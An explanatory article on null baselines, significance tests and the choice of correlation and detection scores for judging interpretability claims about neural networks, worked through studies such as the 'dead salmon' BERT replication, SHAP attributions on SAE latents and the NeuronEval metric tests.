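# Null Baselines and Significance Tests for Interpretability Faithfulness Scores

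## What is being scored, and what a null baseline is for

Interpretability research studies what a neural network represents internally and which of its parts carry out which steps. Researchers usually support their claims with a faithfulness score, a number that measures how well an explanation agrees with what the network represents or does. For example, they might report that a small classifier recovers the mood of a sentence from the network's internal state 80% of the time, or that a handful of components reproduces most of the network's behaviour on some task. Such a score is hard to interpret alone because the same method may give nearly the same score where there is nothing to find. A null baseline is the score the method gets in a case where the claimed relation is absent by construction.

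### The dead salmon and its copy in BERT

The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygenation in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and the analyst tests each voxel for a change during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what they were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels counted as active, and several of them formed a cluster in the brain cavity.

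About eight of 8,064 voxels would pass a threshold of one in a thousand in pure noise. Sixteen is twice that, but neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, partly because analysts smooth the image, so false positives tend to cluster. After the team applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

For the 2010 journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues also counted how many fMRI papers corrected for multiple comparisons. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant studies from 2008 (74%) did so. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found corrected statistics in 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017, though nobody can tell how much of that change was due to the salmon study. *Go Figure* (2025), a paper on images in neuroscience, argues that the study's one message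 was to adjust for multiple comparisons, though people still cite the study as evidence that fMRI does not work.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, adapted the experiment to a language model. They gave BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They then searched its internal state for traces of sentiment, meaning whether a review was favourable. Some principal components of that state (the directions along which it varies most) correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A classifier trained on the same state also predicted sentiment better than chance.

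These two results have different causes. The correlations arise the same way as the salmon result. With 100 components to test, about five will pass a 0.05 threshold by luck, and correcting for the number of tests removes them. The classifier, however, can succeed without luck, because random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence. A review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a classifier can learn the difference. More data would only make that result more certain, so a researcher has to compare the trained network with an untrained one to find out whether training contributed to it.

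### The parts of a network

A network such as BERT processes its input in a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A neuron is one unit of a layer, with one activation per input position, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Many claims are about directions because a network can spread one quantity over hundreds of neurons.

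A probe is a small model, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen variable from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and it doesn't require the researcher to choose a variable in advance. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, has its own direction and an activation that is zero on most inputs. Researchers try to work out what a latent stands for by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

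A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections hypothesized to carry out a particular task. Researchers usually check a circuit by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with a neutral value, and observing the effect on the output. Unlike ablation, a probe doesn't change the computation, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats a probe's success as evidence of correlation, not of use.

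### Three kinds of ground truth

A faithfulness score measures agreement with a reference, and the strength of the resulting claim depends on the reference used. Most often it is a set of labels that people have given to the inputs. Labels are easy to collect for almost any subject, but they describe the input rather than the model, and they include the annotators' errors. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) probed a small Llama model for ten emotions, using short descriptions of situations that contributors had written for a given emotion. The data has separate labels for "afraid" and "terrified", and for "angry" and "furious". If a probe confuses the labels in one of these pairs, the probe may be failing, or the text may not support the distinction.

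Some values are known by construction. If a prompt asks for 17 + 25, the sum is 42, and no annotator has to judge it. Researchers can also write an algorithm directly into a network's weights, by hand or with a compiler, so that they know the mechanism as well as the answer. These networks are most useful for testing interpretability methods. A method that cannot recover a known mechanism deserves little trust elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence, because trained networks may be much messier than compiled ones.

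The remaining kind of ground truth is an effect measured by intervention. Suppose a researcher claims that a latent pushes a model towards answering "True". Ablating the latent and recording how often the answer changes gives a reference value that comes from the network itself. This value still depends on choices, such as whether to replace the latent's activation with zero or with its average. A second component that does the same job can also hide the effect completely.

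### What a significance test measures

For example, a probe might classify 20 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, and get 15 right. The null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that the researcher wants to rule out, here that the probe is guessing and has an even chance of being right on each review. The test statistic is the number that summarises the result, here the 15 correct answers. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.02, the same as the probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin.

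The effect size is a separate quantity that measures how far the score lies above the baseline, here 25 percentage points (75% against 50%). A second probe that gets 1,050 of 2,000 reviews right has a p-value of about 0.013, lower than the first probe's, but an effect size of 2.5 points. The larger test set gives stronger evidence of a much smaller effect, so a reader who sees only the two p-values would rank the probes in the wrong order.

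A false positive is a result that passes the threshold even though the null hypothesis is true. With a threshold of 0.05, testing a single useless direction has at most a 5% chance of producing a false positive. Testing 20 unrelated useless directions raises the chance of at least one to about 64%.

People often misread p-values. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the probe is guessing, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that it is. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it together, including the assumption that nobody picked the analysis because its p-value was small. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings are widespread even among people with advanced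 statistical training.

### Four questions about one score

In the example above, the null hypothesis was guessing. For a network, guessing is only one of several uninteresting explanations for a score, and researchers often treat a single score as if it ruled out all of them. There are at least four questions to answer, and each needs its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison | What it leaves open |
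|---|---|---|
| Is agreement above chance? | Guessing, the commonest label, or the same method with shuffled labels | The network may merely pass on the wording of its input |
| Is it above what an untrained network gives? | The same method on a copy with random weights | The gain may come entirely from learned word vectors at the bottom of the network |
| Is it above what the input alone gives? | A classifier that sees the text and no activations | A better text classifier might close the gap |
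| Does the network use the variable? | Ablation or replacement, against the same operation on matched controls | Other components may do the same job |

The emotion probe shows how much the choice of baseline matters. At layer 11 it classified 63.6% of held-out descriptions correctly. With ten equally common emotions, chance is 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%, so the answer to the first question is yes. But a classifier that saw only weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's token embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words or word pieces before any layer has processed them, reached 54.5%. Vocabulary alone can therefore account for 44.6 of the 53.6 points by which the probe beats chance. The remaining nine points could reflect the model's processing of the sentence. On a test set of 800 descriptions, they amount to about 72 extra correct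 answers, a real gain but much smaller than the comparison with chance suggests.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this comparison into a rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and a classifier trained on the prompt text. The paper reports the probe's best accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. This is a good rule, but picking the highest accuracy across many layers favours the probe unless the layer is chosen on separate data. Bollepally and colleagues chose layer 11 by cross-validation on the training data before using the test set.

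An untrained network and a text classifier are different controls, and their results can differ in either direction. Random layers degrade the word information they pass on, so an untrained network can score below a simple word count, which makes it easy to beat. A trained network can also beat its untrained copy only because training gave it good word vectors, while the layers above them add nothing. Researchers need both comparisons to claim that a network computes a variable rather than receives it.

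None of these comparisons tests whether the model uses the information a probe decodes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, when the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder in two ways: by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe, and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%.

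The gap between 27% and 6% is somewhat overstated. When the team ranked the latents on half the data and ablated them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for shared latents, 8.5% for probe-only latents and 1.0% for random ones, so probe-only latents do have some effect on the answer. Latents chosen for their influence on the output would also be expected to influence it. Still, closeness to the probe's direction is a poor guide to which latents matter.

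Interventions need null baselines too, because pushing activations in almost any direction may change the output a little. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two. The first is a random direction with the same statistical spread as real activations, which tests whether any typical direction would move the output. The second comes from running the whole fitting procedure on shuffled labels, which tests whether the procedure produces an effect by itself. A direction could beat the random baseline but not the shuffled one, and a paper that used only the random baseline would report it as a success.

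### Four ways to be wrong

Méloux and colleagues sort the failures of interpretability findings into estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. A null baseline addresses only some of these well.

Estimation error comes from finite data. With few inputs, or many candidates to search through, a score can be high by chance, as when an fMRI study found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Null baselines are best at catching this kind of error, because repeating the same search on shuffled labels or random networks also produces high scores by chance.

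Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted form fits well. For example, a researcher who considers only linear directions may be studying a variable that the network stores in a curved arrangement. The best direction might correlate with the variable at 0.3, far above any null in a large sample, but account for only 9% of its variance. Comparison with a null baseline does not detect this problem. The remedy is to report the error that remains under the best permitted explanation, which Méloux and colleagues call the residual risk.

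Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, suppose a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, copies it into two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If B is set to zero, the output is still correct, so the circuit containing only A gets a perfect score. So does the circuit containing only B. Both easily beat an empty circuit, which is wrong whenever X is 1, and choosing the smallest circuit does not help because the two are the same size. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the B-only circuit, because the real network outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the A-only circuit, which leaves the circuit containing both.

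Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the common cause of the field's problems. That seems too strong for the salmon example, which ordinary sampling noise and too many tests are enough to explain, but it fits circuits well. A null baseline can reveal a symptom of non-identifiability. If a method also finds high-scoring explanations in random networks, its space of possible explanations is probably too flexible. The two-node example doesn't show this symptom, so both wrong answers would pass the baseline test.

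The mismatch between measurement and claim is the most common of the four failures. Someone measures that a probe can read sentiment from activations, then writes that the network "uses" or "learned" sentiment. Whether a null baseline catches this depends on whether it represents the rival explanation. An untrained BERT is a fair test of whether the network learned sentiment, and Méloux and colleagues found that the trained model did not pass this test on their sentiment task. The same baseline can't test whether the network uses sentiment, because a variable can be far easier to read from a trained network than from any random one and still have no effect on the trained network's output.

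## Choosing a correlation for graded variables

The probes in the previous section sorted inputs into classes, so accuracy could serve as the score. Many claims are about graded quantities instead, for example that a latent tracks how favourable a review is, or that a method's importance values match the effects of ablating each component. The usual score for such a claim is a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of values rise and fall together. The three common coefficients can have very different values on the same data.

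### The three coefficients

Suppose there are n items, such as inputs or latents. For item i, xᵢ is the value of the internal variable (or the claimed importance) and yᵢ is the ground truth. Pearson's r is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the two means. It equals 1 only when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The slope and height of the line make no difference, so an internal variable that always reads three times the true value still gets r = 1. The square, r², is the share of the variance in one list that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

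Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of values. When no two items share a rank, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. Rho equals 1 for any relation that always rises, whether straight or curved, and it ignores how far apart the values are.

Kendall's tau-b compares the items two at a time. C is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders:

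τ_b = (C − D) / √( (n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂) )

Here n₀ = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, n₁ is the number of pairs with equal x values, and n₂ is the number with equal y values. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order in both lists. Tau is usually lower than rho. In a large sample of normally distributed data with r = 0.5, rho is about 0.48 and tau about 0.33, so a threshold for one coefficient doesn't apply to another.

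Rank correlation is the right choice when the claim is only that one quantity rises with another. Suppose x takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and y takes the values 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are both 1, but Pearson's r is 0.76 because the points don't lie on a line. Curved relations are common in networks. For example, a model's output probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so an internal variable that rises steadily with confidence will have a curved relation to them. If the claim is that a direction encodes a quantity linearly, r is the better test, because rho can be 1 even when the relation is curved.

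The other main reason to prefer ranks is that they limit the effect of extreme values. The four corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), have no correlation. Adding one point at (10,10) raises r to 0.99, but rho only to 0.56 and tau-b to 0.50, which are still too high but much less misleading.

### Five items by hand

Suppose a method ranks five components by importance, and a researcher then ablates each one and ranks them by measured effect.

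| Component | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by claimed importance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by measured effect | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so rho = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Of the ten pairs of components, the two rankings disagree on two (A and B, D and E) and agree on the other eight, so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

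The null hypothesis is that the measured order is unrelated to the claimed one, so all 120 possible orders of five items are equally likely. The one-sided p-value is the share of those orders that agree with the claimed order at least as well as the observed one does. For rho, eight orders qualify: the identical order, four that swap one pair of neighbours, and three that swap two separate pairs of neighbours. The p-value is therefore 8/120 = 0.067. For tau, six more orders qualify, so the p-value is 14/120 = 0.117.

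In those six orders, one item jumps over two others, as in 2 3 1 4 5. Tau counts two reversed pairs, the same as for two separate swaps. Rho squares the distances, so the item that moved two places counts for more and rho falls to 0.7. Neither p-value is below 0.05, even though a rho of 0.8 looks high. With five items, only a perfect match or a single swap of neighbours would get below it.

### Masses of zeros

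Most SAE latents are inactive on most inputs, so lists of their activations or effects contain many exact zeros, which are ties. The shortcut formula for rho is wrong when there are ties. The correct procedure gives tied items the average of the ranks they share and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Tau-b corrects for ties in its denominator.

These corrections don't remove the larger problem, which is that a method can score highly just by identifying which latents are active. Suppose 80 of 100 latents are inactive, with a claimed importance and a measured effect of zero, while the other 20 have positive values of both in unrelated orders. Rho is about 0.98 and tau-b about 0.89, which suggests an almost perfect ranking even though the method's ordering of the active latents is uninformative.

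Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran into this problem with a real model in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. SHAP divides a model's prediction among its inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input switches from a reference value to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 7. They trained probes to predict from the latents whether a sentence from a film review was favourable, and used SHAP to score each latent's contribution to the probe's prediction. For ground truth, they changed a latent's activation and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

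In one experiment on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each sentence's own SHAP values with SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences. They used a linear probe and the absolute values of scores and effects. The sentence-level scores had a mean rho of 0.41 with the effects of ablation, against −0.27 for the averaged scores, and they did better on every sentence. But many of the latents were inactive, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. Only sentence-level scores can reflect which latents are active in a given sentence. When Xie and Al-Moubayed kept only the active latents, the advantage disappeared (0.20 against 0.29). With a small neural network as the probe, it reversed (0.08 against 0.37).

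### Signs, selection and sample size

The same study uses two correlations to separate claims that a single correlation can conflate. Importance rho compares the absolute values of the scores with the absolute values of the effects, so it tests whether SHAP identifies the latents that matter. Directional rho keeps the signs, so it tests whether SHAP gets the direction of each latent's effect right. If every score had the right size but the wrong sign, importance rho would still be 1.

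The largest run covered all 116 latents that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active on at least 5% of sentences. The intervention in this run was steering, or adding to a latent's activation, at the last token of the sentence. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Importance rho | Directional rho |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
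| Raw probe weights, linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |

SHAP has some ability to find the important latents, but a rho of 0.279 corresponds to only 8% of the variance in the ranks. It did not predict direction, while the raw weights of the linear probe did. The formula for a linear probe suggests why. A latent's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation on the evaluation sentences and its mean on 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling error, and multiplying the weight by it makes the sign of the average SHAP value close to arbitrary.

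A low rho doesn't by itself show that the scores are wrong, because the measurement could be too crude to detect a real match. To check this, Xie and Al-Moubayed built sentences with a known source of sentiment. When they added a short clause containing a sentiment word, sentence-level SHAP values correlated at 0.54 with each latent's contribution to the resulting change. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the correlation was 0.25. So the set-up can detect agreement, but much better for additions than for deletions. Also, SHAP explained the probe, while the ground truth measured GPT-2. A perfect explanation of the probe could still score badly if the probe relied on latents that GPT-2 doesn't use.

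The study also shows how much the choice of items matters. Besides the full set of 116 latents, it used 20 drawn at random and the 20 with the largest SHAP values. Selecting the top of a list normally lowers a correlation, because the selected items have similar scores and noise then makes up more of the differences between them. For example, if two normally distributed variables correlate at 0.6, the correlation among the top fifth on one of them is about 0.33. A comparison between methods is unfair if the items were selected by one method's scores, because only that method's range has narrowed.

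The results did not follow this pattern. With steering at every token and the linear probe, importance rho was 0.36 for the top 20, 0.24 for all 116, and −0.08 for the first random 20. Ten random draws of 20 averaged 0.26, so the first draw was unlucky. The paper's warning that the confidence interval with 20 latents covers most of the range from −1 to 1 is slightly overstated. If the true rho were zero, about 95% of samples of 20 would fall between −0.44 and 0.44. That range is still wide enough to hide a moderate correlation or produce a spurious one, and the difference between the top 20 and the full set is well within it.

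### Near-zero values, and squaring before comparing

Values close to zero, unlike exact zeros, have distinct ranks, but the order of those ranks may be mostly noise. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a study of whether an open model can explain a closed one, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Eleven models answered true-or-false questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. The team deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and defined that sentence's attribution as the resulting change in the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false".

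Two runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same prompts gave attributions that correlated at r = 0.953 but rho = 0.869. Most sentences hardly affect the answer, so small fluctuations between runs change their ranking. Rho gives these changes as much weight as changes in rank among the sentences that matter, whereas r depends mainly on the large values.

The gap between r and rho is larger when comparing different models. The median r² between two models' attributions was 0.451, and the median rho was 0.392. The paper describes the first figure as slightly higher than the second, but r² and rho are on different scales. Taking the square root of 0.451 gives an r of 0.67, compared with a rho of 0.39. Noise between runs can't account for most of that gap, since even GPT-4o's order was fairly stable from run to run. The models' attributions seem to agree on the few sentences with large effects and much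 less on the order of the rest.

In another of the study's results, the rank correlation was the stronger one. Chlenski and colleagues measured how far each deletion moved an open model's final internal state, and asked whether this distance predicted the size of the attribution in another model. The median rho was 0.489 and the median r² was 0.108. Rho has to be squared before the two are compared, which gives 0.24. The rank relation is therefore about twice as strong by this measure, which is a sign of curvature or of extreme values that distort r.

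Signs also matter when comparing attributions with attention scores, which measure how much a model draws on each part of its input. Attention scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a sentence supports the answer "true" or "false". Average attention in one model accounted for 0.2% of the variance in another model's signed attributions but 20% of the variance in their absolute size. A researcher who tested only the signed values would overstate the result by concluding that attention contains no information about importance.

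### Pooling across prompts

Each prompt contained instructions to the model, a passage and a question. The extreme values that distorted r came from the instructions. Deleting an instruction moved the internal state a long way but barely changed the answer. The r² between the distance the state moved and the size of the attribution was 0.108 for all the text together but 0.425 for the passage sentences alone, so pooling different kinds of text had hidden a substantial relation.

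Pooling questions whose answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false" can also create agreement, because the two groups form separate clusters and any two competent models will put the same questions in each. The median r² between two models' log-odds was 0.718 over all questions, but 0.498 among the "true" questions alone and 0.407 among the "false" ones. It fell to about 0.2 among questions that had the same correct answer and that both models got right. The last figure probably exaggerates the drop, because keeping only correct answers also narrows the range of the log-odds.

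This affects one of the study's main findings, that models agree more about the answer than about the reasons for it. In the pooled data, all 55 pairs of models agreed more on log-odds than on attributions. Among questions that both models got right, with each of the two answers analyzed separately, only two or three pairs did.

A baseline with shuffled values can show how much of a correlation comes from pooling. How far each deletion moved the internal states of two open models was closely correlated between them, with a median r² of 0.843. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's values among pieces of text with the same role and position in the prompt, which removes any correlation due to what the text says, and the r² was still 0.681. On passage sentences alone, the r² fell from 0.599 to 0.046 after the shuffle, so most of the 0.599 reflects the content.

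The usual remedy is to compute the correlation within each group and average the results, but this works only with the right groups. Subtracting each prompt's mean changed none of the study's median r² values by more than 0.05, because the important differences were between parts of a prompt and between answers. Pooling also makes ordinary p-values too small, because pieces of text from the same prompt are not independent observations. The study had 27,516 pieces from 3,270 prompts, so the team resampled whole prompts to compute confidence intervals.

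### The reference matters as much as the coefficient

Researchers sometimes compare attribution methods with each other because this takes less compute than intervening on the model, but it is a poor substitute. For the neural-network probe in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but none of them correlated with the measured effects above 0.28 in the run over all 116 latents. Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rho between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on choices such as the reference input, so two methods can differ without either containing an error.

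Measured effects don't settle the matter either, because there are several ways to measure them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three criteria in wide use:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change when the input is altered. Lower is better.
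- Sufficiency is the drop in output when the model sees only the features that the explanation names. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when those features are removed. Higher is better.

Their example is a model with four input features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Each of three explanations assigns an attribution to every feature and names the two features with the highest attributions.

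| Explanation | Attributions | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks first under each criterion, and a better correlation coefficient would not resolve the disagreement. Measured against the single-feature effects, rho is 1 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.6 for C, but C is the best explanation by comprehensiveness.

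The cause is an interaction between features. Removing feature 3 causes a drop of 2 points and removing feature 4 a drop of 1, but removing both causes a drop of 19, as if either could replace the other. If the effects were additive, A would come first on all three criteria. The example is artificial, so it shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria test different claims, and that the choice between them should depend on the explanation's intended use. For work on a network's internals, this means choosing the intervention to fit the claim. Ablating latents one at a time tests what each contributes when the rest are in place. To test whether a set of latents is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers need to keep the set and remove everything else.

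### Which coefficient to use

| Data | Main score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is a straight-line relation | Pearson's r | Rho, since a large gap suggests a curve or extreme values |
| The relation rises but may be curved, or there are a few extreme values | Spearman's rho | A scatter plot |
| Few items, or many tied grades | Kendall's tau-b | An exact p-value from reordering the items |
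| Mostly exact zeros | Rho or tau-b among active items | A separate yes-or-no score for which items are active |
| A few large values and many near zero | Pearson's r | Rho among items larger than the variation between repeat runs |
| Several prompts, answers or kinds of text | The chosen coefficient within each group | The pooled value and the number of groups |

For most graded variables, rho is a sensible default, with r reported beside it on the same scale. If the two are close, the choice matters little. A researcher should choose the main coefficient before seeing the results, because trying all three and reporting the highest is a small search. Whether to use signed or absolute values should depend on the claim. "This latent makes the model more favourable" needs signed values, while "this latent matters" needs only absolute ones. Where possible, the score should cover every eligible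 item. If that is impractical, a random sample is safer than the top of the list.

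## Choosing a score for rare or yes-or-no variables

Many claims are about yes-or-no variables, for example that a neuron fires on city names. Most such concepts are rare, and several familiar scores are uninformative when one answer is much more common than the other. If 1% of tokens (words or word pieces) carry a concept, a neuron that never fires has 99% accuracy as a detector of that concept.

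### One neuron and 10,000 tokens

Suppose a researcher explains a neuron's activity with a concept that appears in 100 of 10,000 tokens. The neuron fires on all 100 and on 900 others, so the explanation covers only a tenth of the tokens on which the neuron fires. The explanation's accuracy is still 0.91, because the concept is absent and the neuron does not fire on the remaining 9,000 tokens.

Several other scores depend on whether the neuron or the concept is treated as the truth. If the explanation is meant to predict when the neuron fires, the neuron is the truth. Recall is then the share of the neuron's active tokens that carry the concept (100/1,000 = 0.10), and precision is the share of tokens with the concept on which the neuron fires (100/100 = 1). If the researcher wants to use the neuron to detect the concept, the concept is the truth and the two values swap. Huang, Geiger and colleagues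 (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat the neuron as the truth, while *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) treats human annotations as the truth.

The remaining scores are:

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 100/(1,000 + 100) = 0.18. It is the same whichever list is the truth.
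- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens with both the concept and a firing neuron, divided by the number with at least one of them: 100/1,000 = 0.10. It is also symmetric, and it always ranks explanations in the same order as F1.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counting half. With the concept as the truth, the neuron is silent on 9,000 of the 9,900 negative tokens and tied on 900, so the AUC is (9,000 + 450)/9,900 = 0.95.
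- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the precision at every possible threshold, weighted by the recall gained at each step. With the concept as the truth it is 0.10.
- Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on tokens with the concept minus its average on the rest, here 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. It groups tokens by the concept, so the concept acts as the truth.

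The table also includes the opposite error, an explanation that is too broad. In this case, the concept is present on 1,000 tokens, but the neuron fires on only 100 of them.

| Score | Truth | Explanation too narrow | Explanation too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Neuron | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Precision | Neuron | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AUC | Neuron | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| AUC | Concept | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Mean activation difference | Concept | 0.91 | 0.10 |
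| AUPRC | Neuron | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AUPRC | Concept | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Pearson's r | Either | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| F1 | Either | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IoU | Either | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each version of AUC gives a near-perfect score to one of the two bad explanations. Pearson's r, F1 and IoU are low for both, but they don't show which error occurred, so they should be reported with precision and recall.

F1, IoU and AUPRC also have no fixed chance level. A neuron firing on 1,000 random tokens would get an F1 of about 0.02 for the rare concept, so 0.18 is poor but well above chance. If half of all tokens carried the concept, a neuron that fired on every token would get an F1 of 0.67 despite carrying no information about the concept. These scores therefore need a null baseline computed at the same frequencies.

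### NeuronEval and its two tests

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores in a common framework called NeuronEval. The framework reduces an evaluation to an activation vector (the neuron's activation on each input), a concept vector (whether each input contains the concept, or the probability that it does) and a score that compares the two. Studies that look very different often differ only in the source of the concept vector, such as human raters, labelled data or a model's predictions.

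Their first example is a neuron that fires on pets. The six input pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, and its activations are the ground truth.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for "animal", which is too broad, and precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, so only IoU distinguishes "pet" from all three.

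In both tests, the researcher first scores a neuron against its correct concept. For the Missing Labels Test, they then delete each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. For the Extra Labels Test, they add labels to random inputs until the concept has roughly twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. They then recompute the score, which should fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if the score falls by this much for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

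When a neuron fires rarely, some scores barely change even if many of its labels are wrong or missing. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs and matches its concept exactly, so every score is 1. Adding ten false labels halves precision and IoU and lowers F1 to 0.67 and Pearson's r to 0.71. Recall stays at 1, and AUC with the neuron as the truth falls only to 0.9995, because the ten errors are a tiny share of the 9,990 negative cases. Deleting five of the original ten labels instead has almost no effect on the mean activation difference or on AUC with the concept as the truth, because the five errors are a tiny share of the 9,995 unlabelled inputs.

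### Which scores passed

Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. The table shows how often selected scores fell as they should, averaged over eight sets of real neurons from image and language models. The last column comes from a second evaluation on neurons with known concepts.

| Score (truth) | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Known concepts |
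|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC (neuron) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision (neuron) | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC (neuron) | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| AUC (concept) | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Recall (neuron) | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
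| Pearson's r, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Spearman's rho | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

In the second evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues mostly used neurons in a model's final layer. Training ties each of these neurons to one answer, such as an image class or a next token, so the correct explanation is known. The researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest, where 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over ten set-ups.

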